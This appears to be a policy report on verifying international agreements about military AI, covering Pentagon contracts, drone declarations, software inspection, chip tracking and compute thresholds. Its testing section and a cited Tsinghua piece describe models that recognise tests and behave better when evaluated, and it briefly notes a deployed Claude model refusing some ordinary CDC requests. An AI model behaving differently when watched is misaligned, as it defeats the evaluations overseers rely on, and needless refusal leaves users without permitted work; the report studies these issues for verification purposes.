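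The Pentagon's contracts give it a way to ask developers about their models. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of paperwork that The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. They cover agreements from July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The developers brief the Pentagon on their models' performance and forecast risks, and may receive test datasets and mission briefings in return. A February 2026 amendment also provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the armed forces, including at the combatant commands that run American operations. The Pentagon blacked out the amendment's entire section on "System Oversight", so outsiders cannot tell who checks the results.

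These contracts put the Pentagon in a better position than the civilian agencies that depend on voluntary reports, because the Pentagon can make disclosure a condition of payment for the models it buys, as the Air Force could with its missiles.

The government knows more than the company about how the armed forces use a model. In March 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command had used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". An American strike on the first day of that war killed 120 schoolchildren. According to Biddle, Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether his company's tools had played a part, and he said he did not know.

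### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote that the limits came from the company's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not questioning the military's expertise in its own operations. Anthropic did not think Claude could yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably.

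On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pentagon head Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage the government. A district court in California ruled in August that this was illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under another law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked for a rehearing and the case was still pending in November. Seventeen former officials warned that the September ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*).

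The two restrictions were written promises. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or detect a breach through the model itself. A foreign government that negotiated the same limits with Washington would know even less, because it would have neither a contract nor engineers who understood the model.

The government's arguments in court would also be awkward in a treaty negotiation. It first suggested that Anthropic might have a back door into deployed models, then backed away from this and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. At the appeal hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas raised the concern that "the model is still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A rival could cite the same concern as a reason to distrust any declaration about the supplier's model.

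The Pentagon meanwhile found replacements, signing agreements in May with seven other companies, including OpenAI and Google, to put their AI on classified networks, DW reported. As of September, it was preparing to finish moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). A treaty declaration from February that named the models in use would have been badly out of date by the autumn, and satellite images could not have shown the change.

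### Where civilian and military use blur

*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) examines how hard it is for one state to tell another's civilian AI from its military AI. Hickey, who worked at OpenAI, takes the idea of distinguishability from Vaynman and Volpe but applies it separately to four parts of a model's development and use.

The same chips, data and algorithms can produce a civilian model or a military one, though it is at least possible to track chips. A model's capabilities are also ambiguous, and become more so as models become more general. A model that helps doctors with diagnoses could also help medics sort casualties on a battlefield. The system built around a model can also have both civilian and military uses. A company could fine-tune a model for commercial deliveries, and an army could adapt the result for military supplies. Finally, ambiguity depends on deployment, especially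 on how closely the civilian and military versions resemble each other.

The problem is less severe once a model is inside a machine. Hickey rates distinguishability as very low for algorithms, medium for software and high for hardware. His example is Aegis, an American missile defence system whose older, narrower software can stop short- and medium-range missiles but would do badly against longer-range ones. Deploying it can therefore signal a limited purpose. A general model that could learn to track any missile would make this signal harder to believe, although the interceptors would still have a limited range.

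Hickey also suggests a measure of how much civilian progress helps the military. If a new model is *x* per cent better at civilian work and makes military systems *y* per cent better, the ratio is *y*/*x*. A model that improved office work by 20 per cent and military planning by 15 per cent would have a ratio of 0.75. At a ratio near 1, a rival would have reason to treat every commercial release as a military advance. In 2024 Hickey thought the ratio was low because military use was "very limited". Military use is no longer very limited, and the ratio has probably risen, though it would be very hard to measure.

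An inspector who knew a model's name would still know little about what it would do. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem. A model's behaviour also depends on its prompts and tools, so the same weights could summarise maintenance reports in one office and rank targets in another. INF inspectors could tell an SS-20 from an SS-25 by measuring a missile stage, but two drones running different models can have identical dimensions.

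### A declaration for a drone fleet

Imagine a treaty on AI-enabled armed drones, under which a government must declare a fleet of 600 drones of one type. The declaration might have twelve entries:

| Entry | Hypothetical answer | Who can supply it | Could a rival check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Number of drones | 600 | Government alone | Yes, by counting |
| 2. Location | Four named bases | Government alone | Yes, by visiting |
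| 3. Range and payload | 40 km, 3 kg | Government alone | Mostly, from size and weight |
| 4. Onboard processor | One AI chip of a named type | Government and contractor | Yes, by opening a sample |
| 5. Rule on firing | An officer approves every strike | Government alone | Hardly |
| 6. Model and version | A named model, updated on 1 March | Contractor and developer | Only with access to the software |
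| 7. Prompts and tools | Maps, cameras, flight controls | Contractor | Only with access to the software |
| 8. Training data | General data and military images | Developer and contractor | No |
| 9. Test results | 1,000 simulated missions, no unapproved strike | Developer, contractor and government | Only by repeating the tests |
| 10. Record of use | 250 missions last year | Government alone | Hardly |
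| 11. Other copies of the model | Number and holders | Developer, unless the weights are public | No |
| 12. Behaviour in untested situations | Blank | Nobody | No |

The government can fill in five of the twelve entries alone (1, 2, 3, 5 and 10). It needs a company's help with six more. Most of these concern a product it has bought, so it could get the answers by requiring them in the contract. The number of other copies is different because it concerns the developer's whole business. No contract or law would help with entry 12.

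A government may also have a contract without being sure what it says. The Intercept received a document in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that would rarely turn down a request. OpenAI said that the document was a draft and that it had rejected this wording. The government's own lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then hours later said to disregard the confirmation (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). If a government lawyer cannot immediately tell which version of a contract applies, an official filling in entries 6 and 7 may not be able to either.

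Software updates would cause more errors in the declaration than ignorance would. If the contractor updates the drones every two weeks and each notice reaches the other side five days late, the declared version will be wrong more than a third of the time. A single update could change entries 6 to 9 without affecting the first four, and could also change the drones' behaviour in ways that nobody has tested.

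The entries that a rival could check most easily are the number of drones, their location, their size and their chips. The government does not need a company's help with the first three, so private ownership does little to weaken the part of the declaration that resembles New START. But a rival would learn almost nothing about the AI from that part, since a fleet with no AI could have the same number, location and size.

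### Inspecting the software

Mittelsteadt proposes a way to check the rule on firing (entry 5) without opening the whole drone. The drone's designers would divide its software and electronics into verification zones, which inspectors may examine, and quarantine zones, which they may not examine and must assume contain AI. The part that releases the weapon would be in a verification zone, and an inspector would trace every route by which a command could reach that part. If a command to fire could come from a quarantine zone, the drone would fail the inspection.

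A short program would act as a checkpoint between the zones, deciding which commands may pass. It could let a navigation model send target coordinates but accept the order to fire only from an officer's console. An inspector might be able to read such a program in full, even if nobody could understand the model.

This would remove much of the difficulty about private knowledge, because the inspector would need no weights, training data or test results from the developer, and the ministry could make the contractor open the checkpoint. But most existing weapons are not divided so neatly, so engineers would have to redesign them, and showing a rival part of a weapon's software may help it to attack the rest. Inspecting the checkpoint can confirm that an officer has to press a button, but not that the officer considers each suggestion first, and an officer who approves 80 an hour may barely do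 so.

A simpler inspection would look for specialised AI chips. Large drones that must react quickly may need them, but an ordinary processor can run enough AI for a small drone. Finding no AI chips would therefore prove little about the fleet of 600.

Inspectors also need to know that the software stays the same after they leave. They could record a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the whole program. Changing a single character of the program produces a completely different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the program. If the hash is the same at the next visit, so is the code. However, a different hash shows only that something changed, and with fortnightly updates the hash would differ at nearly every visit. The method therefore works much better for a checkpoint that seldom needs changing than for a model that is updated often.

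Mittelsteadt also suggests attaching a sensor that measures the faint radio emissions of the drone's electronics, which change when it runs unfamiliar code. In Pentagon-funded research, a similar method detected malicious software more than 99 per cent of the time. False alarms might be the bigger problem, because wear, power lines and radar jamming can also change the emissions. If each of the 600 drones gave one false alarm every 1,000 days, the inspectors would have to investigate about four a week.

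Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, consider inspections a weak option until someone solves the problem of updates. A state could install forbidden software as soon as the inspectors left, much faster than it could build a missile. Continuous monitoring might catch this, but an innocent update could then set off a false alarm just before a conflict. They suggest putting the permitted functions into hardware that software cannot alter, such as read-only memory. That would be reasonable for a checkpoint, but it would deprive armed forces of the frequent improvements they buy commercial models to get.

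### The limits of testing

If inspectors cannot understand a model by reading it, they might try testing it. Suppose the drones complete 1,000 independent simulated missions without an unapproved strike, as entry 9 claims. If the true chance of such a strike on each mission is *p*, the chance of a perfect record is

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰.

A system that made an unapproved strike on 3 missions in every 1,000 (*p* = 0.003) would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing every test. Over 10,000 real missions, it would make about 30 such strikes. Ruling out a rate ten times lower with the same confidence would take about 10,000 tests with no unapproved strike.

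This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real missions and that the model behaves the same way in both. An enemy will try to create situations that the testers did not think of. Growing evidence also shows that models can sometimes recognise a test. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test could pass 10,000 of them and still be unsafe in use, so more tests of the same kind would not help.

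According to Fujimoto and Benz, researchers also cannot yet settle the matter by examining a model's internals. A developer can still report the failures it has found, as Anthropic did when it explained why Claude was not ready for autonomous warfare. Such reports help a ministry decide what to buy, but they do not let it promise a rival that there are no other failures.

Letting a rival test a model could also expose military secrets. Hickey proposes a "Digital Treaty on Open Skies", under which states would test each other's models, beginning with allies. It is named after an agreement that let states fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. But if a contractor has fine-tuned a model on secret military data, a skilled questioner may be able to extract some of that data, as the AI safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf warned in her interview with DefenseScoop. The transparency–security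 trade-off would then apply to every question a foreign tester asked.

Unpredictable models could also break an agreement that both governments wanted to keep. At the start of the Second World War, Britain and Germany both refrained from bombing each other's cities. In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and bombed central London by mistake. Britain retaliated against Berlin, and the restraint collapsed. Lamberth and Scharre use the episode to argue that limits are fragile when a state can violate them by accident. A drone that attacked a forbidden target because of a software error could have the same effect, and the other side would have little reason to believe it was an error.

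### Limiting the drones, or how armies use them

An agreement could avoid most of these difficulties by not regulating the AI model at all. Lamberth and Scharre suggest limiting physical features that outsiders can observe, such as size, weight, range and payload. If governments feared swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, whatever software they run. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missiles, because a limit on only nuclear-armed missiles would have been hard to verify. Hickey also thinks limits on weapons platforms are more workable than limits on models.

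For the hypothetical fleet, such a treaty would require only the first three entries, which the government could supply without asking any company for information. This is the best answer to the argument about private developers, at least for drones.

It would, however, require armies that rely on small drones to give up the simple ones along with the dangerous ones, and Lamberth and Scharre themselves find that states rarely give up weapons they consider valuable. A numerical cap would be easier to accept, but a better model could make the same 600 drones much more dangerous, just as putting several warheads on each missile undermined SALT's limits on launchers. Small drones are also easier to hide than missiles, and soldiers can arm civilian ones.

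Governments could instead agree on how AI systems must behave. For example, they might require unmanned warships to keep a certain distance from other ships, which a rival's crew could observe. Or they could limit the purpose of a weapon. The treaty on blinding lasers bans lasers designed to cause permanent blindness but does not limit the power of lasers. States have so far kept to it.

Developers' private knowledge is hardly an obstacle to a limit on how militaries use AI models. The government writes the rules on firing, gives the orders and can keep the logs, while the developer may know nothing about any of them. A rival government lacks this information. It cannot tell from a crater whether an officer or a model chose the target, and an army would be very reluctant to give an enemy the logs that might show this.

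Limits on platforms would not cover AI software that isn't tied to a particular type of weapon. When Central Command used a commercial model to identify targets in Iran, there was no special aircraft or missile to count. The same is true of AI in a nuclear command post or a cyber unit. A limit on such uses would be easy to write but very hard to check. Lamberth and Scharre's other option is to restrict the computing hardware that models depend on, which would at least give a rival something physical to look for.

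## Verification through chips and data centres

Satellites can photograph the data centres where companies train AI models, though not the models themselves. In the 1970s the United States counted Soviet missile silos from space, so it hardly mattered that Soviet diplomats could tell it little about the missiles. If rival governments could count a country's AI chips and monitor their use, it might also matter less that the country's own government knows little about its AI companies.

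### Why a large training run is hard to hide

Training a model means repeating simple arithmetic an enormous number of times. The H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022, manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, would keep a single H100 busy for

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds,

or almost 8,000 years. A developer that wants to finish in 100 days needs about 29,000 of them. The chips constantly exchange results, so they need very fast connections, and they turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so they need cooling. The whole installation would use roughly 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes.

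Few companies can make such chips, so monitors could start with those companies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites, and small sites are easier to miss. Servers in known places could also help to verify a chip's location by sending it messages and timing the replies. Since no signal travels faster than light, a very quick reply to a server in Texas would show that the chip is not in Beijing. This works only if nobody can extract the secret key that the chip uses to sign its replies.

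*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that chips are easier to account for than the other things training needs, because electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up hardly any space. It suggests checking random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. Its lead author, Mauricio Baker, also reviewed the record of the missile treaties.

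Suppose the factories' records list a million chips, and a state has moved 10,000 of them to a secret site. Inspectors ask to see 300 chips picked at random from the records. The chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. Random visits to declared missile bases could not reveal a base that the government had left off its list. The list of chips comes from the factories, so this check depends much less on the government's honesty and knowledge. Smaller diversions are harder to catch: if only 1,000 chips were missing, 300 checks would reveal it about 26 per cent of the time.

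The records would have gaps at first, because developers already own millions of chips that nobody tracked from the factory. China designs some of its own chips, so American monitors would also need access to Chinese production.

### From chips to training runs

Finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are doing. Baker and colleagues consider agreements on large-scale AI, by which they mean work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. Companies would declare which large groups of chips they own and what they use them for. The other side would then have to establish four things:

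- the declared work took place as the company described it;
- the models, data and code involved obey the agreed rules;
- the declared chips did no other large-scale work;
- there are no large groups of undeclared chips.

A cheater will choose the kind of cheating that monitors are least likely to catch. If monitors have a 90 per cent chance of catching each of three kinds and a 20 per cent chance of catching a fourth, the system as a whole has roughly a 20 per cent chance of catching the cheater.

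A full declaration would include a model's weights, training data and code, which no company would willingly hand to a foreign government. Baker and colleagues propose using trusted hardware to examine them and release only the result. In principle, the company's own government would not need to read the declaration either, though it would have to make the company take part.

### Six layers of evidence

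Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to gather this evidence. They call them layers, because each could in theory cover all four points and make up for failures in the others.

| Layer | What it could reveal | What it needs from the company |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Security features in chips | The code and data that the chips really used | Suitable chips running approved system software |
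| 2. Network taps | Data traffic that does not fit the declared work | Access to the network, and the keys to any encryption |
| 3. Analogue sensors | Power use that the declared work cannot explain | Sensors on its servers, and work that monitors can repeat |
| 4. Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about and report | Regular private contact between staff and monitors |
| 5. Interviews | Contradictions between what different staff say | Staff who will answer agreed questions |
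| 6. National intelligence | Potentially any violation | No cooperation |

The first layer depends on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could sign a certificate listing the code and data used to produce a particular model. A related feature, confidential computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on their encrypted data without either seeing the other's data. A rival could test a model for a forbidden ability and learn only whether it passed, without the developer seeing the test questions. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a confidential safety test of this kind with Anthropic.

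A more drastic version would make chips stop working unless they regularly received a licence. That would enforce the rules as well as check compliance, but whoever issued the licences could switch off another country's AI industry. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such step.

Chips of this kind give the most detailed evidence, but existing ones are probably not secure enough to withstand a determined state. In 2024, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in the relevant technologies of its own chips and those of its competitor AMD. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after selling the chip, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Chinese monitors would also have to trust features designed by an American company, and American monitors would have the same problem with Chinese chips.

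The next two layers avoid some of these problems by putting the monitoring into separate devices. A network tap records a random sample of the data passing between chips, and monitors compare the sample with what the declared work should have produced. Both governments would examine the tap's design to check for a hidden transmitter. Companies could attach simple taps to chips they already own, but recording all the traffic would require redesigning some of the networking hardware.

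Analogue sensors record measurements such as power and temperature. If the declared work should have used 60 per cent of a data centre's usual power for a month and the meters show 90 per cent, the company would have to explain the difference. Monitors could also repeat randomly chosen parts of the training to see whether they get the declared result. This would require a small data centre that both sides trust. The monitoring side would supply and operate the computers, and the inspected side would control what left the building.

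These measurements leave a margin of error that may be too large. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to log all their computing work and publish how much of it goes into making AI more capable. They do not think their basic method would withstand determined cheating, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's bill for computing power and related infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At $2 an hour for each chip, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million, so an error of 6 per cent in that quarter's spending would pay for four such runs.

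The last three layers are a whistleblower programme, interviews and intelligence gathering, which all rely on people. Many people work on a large model. Developers credited 287 contributors for GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. In a whistleblower programme, staff could confidentially read some of their employer's declarations and tell monitors if they were false. Regular in-person meetings would make it harder for the employer to silence whistleblowers. In interviews, staff who had agreed to lie might contradict one another. Intelligence agencies can gather information without permission. Britain, for example, learned about Biopreparat from a defector.

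These human methods could start soonest, since they need little new technology. They also strengthen the other layers, because tampering with a chip or a sensor usually requires several people, any of whom might talk. But a state could entrust a violation to a small, carefully watched group. AI is also taking over some of the work of AI research, which reduces the number of people who would know about a violation.

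A company can make verification easier by keeping good records. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company divides its computing power between different uses. The company also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams. An invited evaluator is very different from a foreign inspector, but a company that has hosted one will already have worked out what an outsider can safely see.

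### What existing hardware can support

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually be confident about compliance, but that the technical layers will probably be possible to get around until there is much more research. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, reach a similar view from deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assume that developers can easily spread training over many sites, that algorithms improve quickly, and that armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work which a treaty might still have to cover. Their overall judgments are:

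| Purpose of the agreement | Verifiable today | Verifiable after five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
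| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Existing hardware can therefore support mostly agreements on cooperation, and none that limit arms. Five years of work might make rules on data centres verifiable. One scheme would need monitoring devices in every data centre covered, and a neutral data centre that both sides had checked to analyse the results. Rules on weapons would remain difficult to verify because weapons move around and armies guard them closely.

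Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about the near future. They agree that most technical methods need years of research, but think inspectors could often do the job instead. Inspectors could already visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that nobody removes them. Scher and Thiergart disagree with Harack and colleagues mainly about politics. They assume that governments want an agreement badly enough to let inspectors in, while Harack and colleagues assume that governments will remain protective of their secrets. Coe and Vaynman's work on why arms control is rare gives reason to prefer Harack and colleagues' assumption.

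One of Scher and Thiergart's suggestions would give inspectors physical access but keep them away from code. Chips in a large training run must exchange far more data than chips that only answer users' questions. A company could connect 128 chips closely to one another and give the group only a slow link to the outside. The group could still run a finished model for customers but could not contribute efficiently to a large training run. An inspector would check the link and ignore the software, much as the Americans at Votkinsk measured a missile stage without studying the missile. Rival states have not yet tried this.

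### Daley's case: declare before you train

Some proposals for using these methods are very ambitious. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research. Daley considers a more modest case, though he still calls it deliberately demanding. Washington and Beijing would not have to stop training, but they would promise to declare in advance any training run above a certain number of operations and to let monitors watch it.

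National laws would require AI companies, cloud providers and owners of large groups of chips to keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A technical secretariat run jointly by the two governments would receive a narrow selection of these records and compare them with chip inventories and other evidence. If something looked wrong, the secretariat could ask for managed access to the site. The governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

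Each side would get a warning before the other trained a powerful model. This is useful if both expect the race to continue and neither expects a short lead to become permanent. A country that thinks it is about to gain a permanent lead would rather keep its next training run secret, as Daley accepts. NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of AI arms control, argues that China is behind in AI models and hardware and would gain by slowing everyone else down. If American officials believe this, they will be suspicious of even a modest agreement, though a promise to give warning would not slow anyone much.

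Daley thinks the bigger danger is that better monitoring could make agreement harder. Records of how busy a company's chips are might show whether it has exceeded the threshold, but also how often it runs experiments, how reliable its equipment is and how quickly the country could gather computing power in a crisis. A rival can combine these records with satellite pictures, job advertisements and published research. It can also keep the records and analyse them years later with better AI, so the country under inspection has to worry about what they might eventually reveal.

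This fear starts the cycle that Daley expects. The country provides less data, and the resulting doubt helps the agreement's opponents in the other country to demand more access. Better analysis can recover some certainty about compliance, but it also makes the remaining data more revealing, which renews the fear. Gallagher described opponents of the nuclear test ban using doubt in a similar way, but seismometers did not become more capable of revealing secrets each year.

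Daley's main remedy is a requirement he calls filterability. It should be possible to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected side should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Suppose the secretariat needs to know whether a run stayed below a limit of 10²⁶ operations. A daily record of chip use would show this but also reveal the company's working habits. A trusted device could instead count the operations and report only at the end whether the total was below the limit. That would protect the company's secrets very well, but the report would come too late to warn of a breach, so the device would have to send an alarm as soon as the count reached the limit.

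Daley notes that even a perfect filter cannot stop intelligence agencies from learning the same things elsewhere. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley calls it "conjecture" that this would work against a hostile state.

He also wants both countries to test the instruments together before their negotiating positions become fixed. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing methods that the nuclear test-ban treaty later adopted. AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, perhaps starting with separate national or unofficial exercises. This is sensible, and the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 shows that rivals can test together quickly once they want to. Joint tests could establish how much a sensor reveals, but the two governments would still have to decide how much doubt to accept.

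Private companies probably make Daley's loop worse, because they have commercial secrets to protect as well as the government's, but they also offer a partial way out. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. If a company used one data centre only for commercial work and the Pentagon's work ran elsewhere, a foreign inspector at the commercial site would learn fewer military secrets. The military sites would still need some kind of check, or each government would move its forbidden work there.

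### Is training compute a good measure of danger?

Suppose the monitoring worked perfectly. A threshold would still be useful only if models above it were more dangerous than models below it. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many AI tests on a single scale, estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take

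10²⁶ ÷ 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴

in two years. That is below even the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵.

Other estimates of the rate differ widely. Older work covering 2012 to 2023 found about threefold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year for developers matching a capability that someone else has already reached. The table shows how many operations a capability that takes 10²⁶ today would need after two years at each rate.

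| Improvement each year | Operations needed after two years | H100s needed to finish in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 |
| 16 times | 3.9 × 10²³ | 110 |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10²² | 8 |

The bottom rows are probably too alarming. A reply to the same essay on the forum LessWrong argues that a few wasteful models, such as Grok 3, produce most of the effect, because almost any later model looks efficient beside them. But if treaty negotiators based their threshold on a wasteful model, other models could soon match its performance well below the limit. Even if efficiency improves only sixfold a year, the job shrinks in two years from 29,000 chips to 800, which is fewer than Baker and colleagues' methods are meant to monitor.

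The negotiators could keep lowering the threshold, but a tenfold reduction would offset only about 15 months of progress at sixfold a year. Each reduction would also bring in more companies and smaller data centres, until monitors were watching ordinary research. Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement can hold back a given capability indefinitely. They would use verification to watch the newest models, which still tend to need the most computation, so that governments could prepare defences before others caught up. This aim is more limited than that of New START, which capped warheads for as long as the treaty lasted.

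In December 2026, Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high. Most of that year's Claude models, including some that had advanced the state of the art, fell below California's compute threshold. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), his colleague Sam McCandlish said that companies usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons, but that Anthropic had decided correcting the record was worth the competitive disadvantage. He also said that Anthropic had recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs since June.

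The disclosure weakens the comparison with missile silos. American analysts knew roughly how many silos the Soviet Union had without being told. Outsiders could see that Anthropic was spending billions of dollars on chips, but not how much of the computation went into any one model until the company disclosed it. A treaty based on training compute would need either the companies' records or devices inside their data centres, because satellite photographs of the buildings would not show how much computation each model used.

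*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous forum post, called the news really bad for agreements that rely on monitoring computation, because small unmonitored groups of chips would become dangerous sooner. Another user replied that Anthropic had said this only of "most" models, so the strongest ones may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. This is a fair reading of Anthropic's words, and a threshold might still catch the models that matter most, but nobody outside the company can say which models those are.

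### Getting more from the same training

Developers usually train a model in two stages. In pretraining it learns to predict text, and in reinforcement learning it is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three Claude models from 2024 and 2025 did almost equally well at predicting text but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text than its o3, but scored 137 against o3's 149. The companies tested their models in different ways, so the scores are not exactly comparable. Even so, an agreement that limited only pretraining would miss much of the improvement, and Kaplan warns that such an agreement might push developers towards riskier reinforcement learning. Counting the computation in both stages would close this gap.

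A limit on training would not cover what happens after training. A model can do better on a hard problem if it works for longer or if many copies work together. Daley points out that this can add abilities without a new training run to declare. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while overall computing capacity grew 2.6 times. A country could obey the limit and still become much more capable by running its existing models on more chips.

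Monitors could also watch models in use. Baker and colleagues' methods cover any work that keeps thousands of chips busy for months, including serving millions of customers, but they do not reliably cover a single command post running a few copies of a model during a war. A tap that recorded every exchange between chips might cover this case, but only if monitors had known from the beginning where the model's weights were.

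### Models too small to count

Many military models would never come near a threshold. If an army needed 10²¹ operations to train a model that recognises vehicles in drone footage, a single H100 could do the training in a month. Baker and colleagues note that small-scale AI may be enough for narrow military uses. An army could also download an open-weight model and train it slightly further on its own images. Monitors might have watched the original training run, perhaps in another country, but they would have no reason to notice the army's additional training.

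NIPP goes further, calling it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons to count and cap. It argues that AI is a general-purpose capability and that countries compete over inputs such as computing power, chip factories and talent. It is right that a drone's software does not resemble a missile. However, two of the three inputs it names are physical and countable, and the proposals would count them. Its objection is stronger against limits on weapons than against an agreement to declare the largest training runs.

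So monitoring chips might help verify the general models that armed forces use for planning, intelligence and cyber operations, at least while those models need large training runs. It would help little with the model on a small drone. Inspectors could carry out every check on data centres without learning what the software on the hypothetical fleet of 600 drones could do.

### What a government would still need to find out

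Monitoring chips and data centres could reduce how much a government needs to know about private AI developers. Officials could let monitors count the chips used to train a model without understanding how the model works. Sensors could check a company's total computing power and the size of its training runs, so officials would not have to rely on their own knowledge or the company's word. The most important list, the list of chips, would come from a handful of factories, so even a badly informed government could help produce a good one.

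A government would still need power over its companies. A foreign monitor cannot install a sensor in a private American data centre without a law or the owner's consent, and chemical inspectors need the same to enter a plant. The law would also have to cover companies that rent chips, including chips abroad. Daley's scheme would need other countries with large data centres to cooperate, because otherwise a company could train its model there.

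Governments would also find it harder to claim that they didn't know about a violation. If a company broke the rules, the other side would want to know whether its government had been involved. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud providers and governments to report violations that they could reasonably have been expected to notice. The other side could then judge a government's likely involvement by whether it had reported the violation promptly. This goes further than the nuclear rules on private research, which allow for the possibility that a government searches properly and finds nothing. The requirement is reasonable for a training run that uses 29,000 chips but would be unfair for one that uses 100.

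The resulting data might also make officials uncomfortable because a joint secretariat could know more about an American company's training runs than the Commerce Department does. The US government would presumably ask for the same data before giving Chinese officials access to it, in which case it would learn more about American developers as a side effect of the treaty.

Hardware helps least in establishing what the finished model can do, which is the question that would most concern a rival. A certificate can prove which model a tester examined and that nobody altered it, but not that the test was a good one. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University in Beijing warns that models are opaque, change rapidly and may behave differently when they recognise a test. Even the developer's engineers, who may know more about such weaknesses than any outsider, may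 not know enough.

Monitoring would also miss models that companies had finished training before it began. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly had several models stronger than any they had released. The chips that trained them are now used for other work, so a government that wanted to declare those models would have to ask the companies about them.

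## The US–China dialogue and incident channel of 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to talks on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for telling each other about incidents. No agreement requires them to go further and list their companies' AI models for each other. But a government can report an incident only once it knows about it, and a private company will often know first.

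### What the two governments agreed

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start official talks on AI. The last such talks had taken place in May 2024, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* by Xiao (2026) of Tsinghua University. Officials held a first session in September during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which quotes China's commerce ministry. Before Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed that the countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. The two presidents then endorsed both the talks and the notification proposal.

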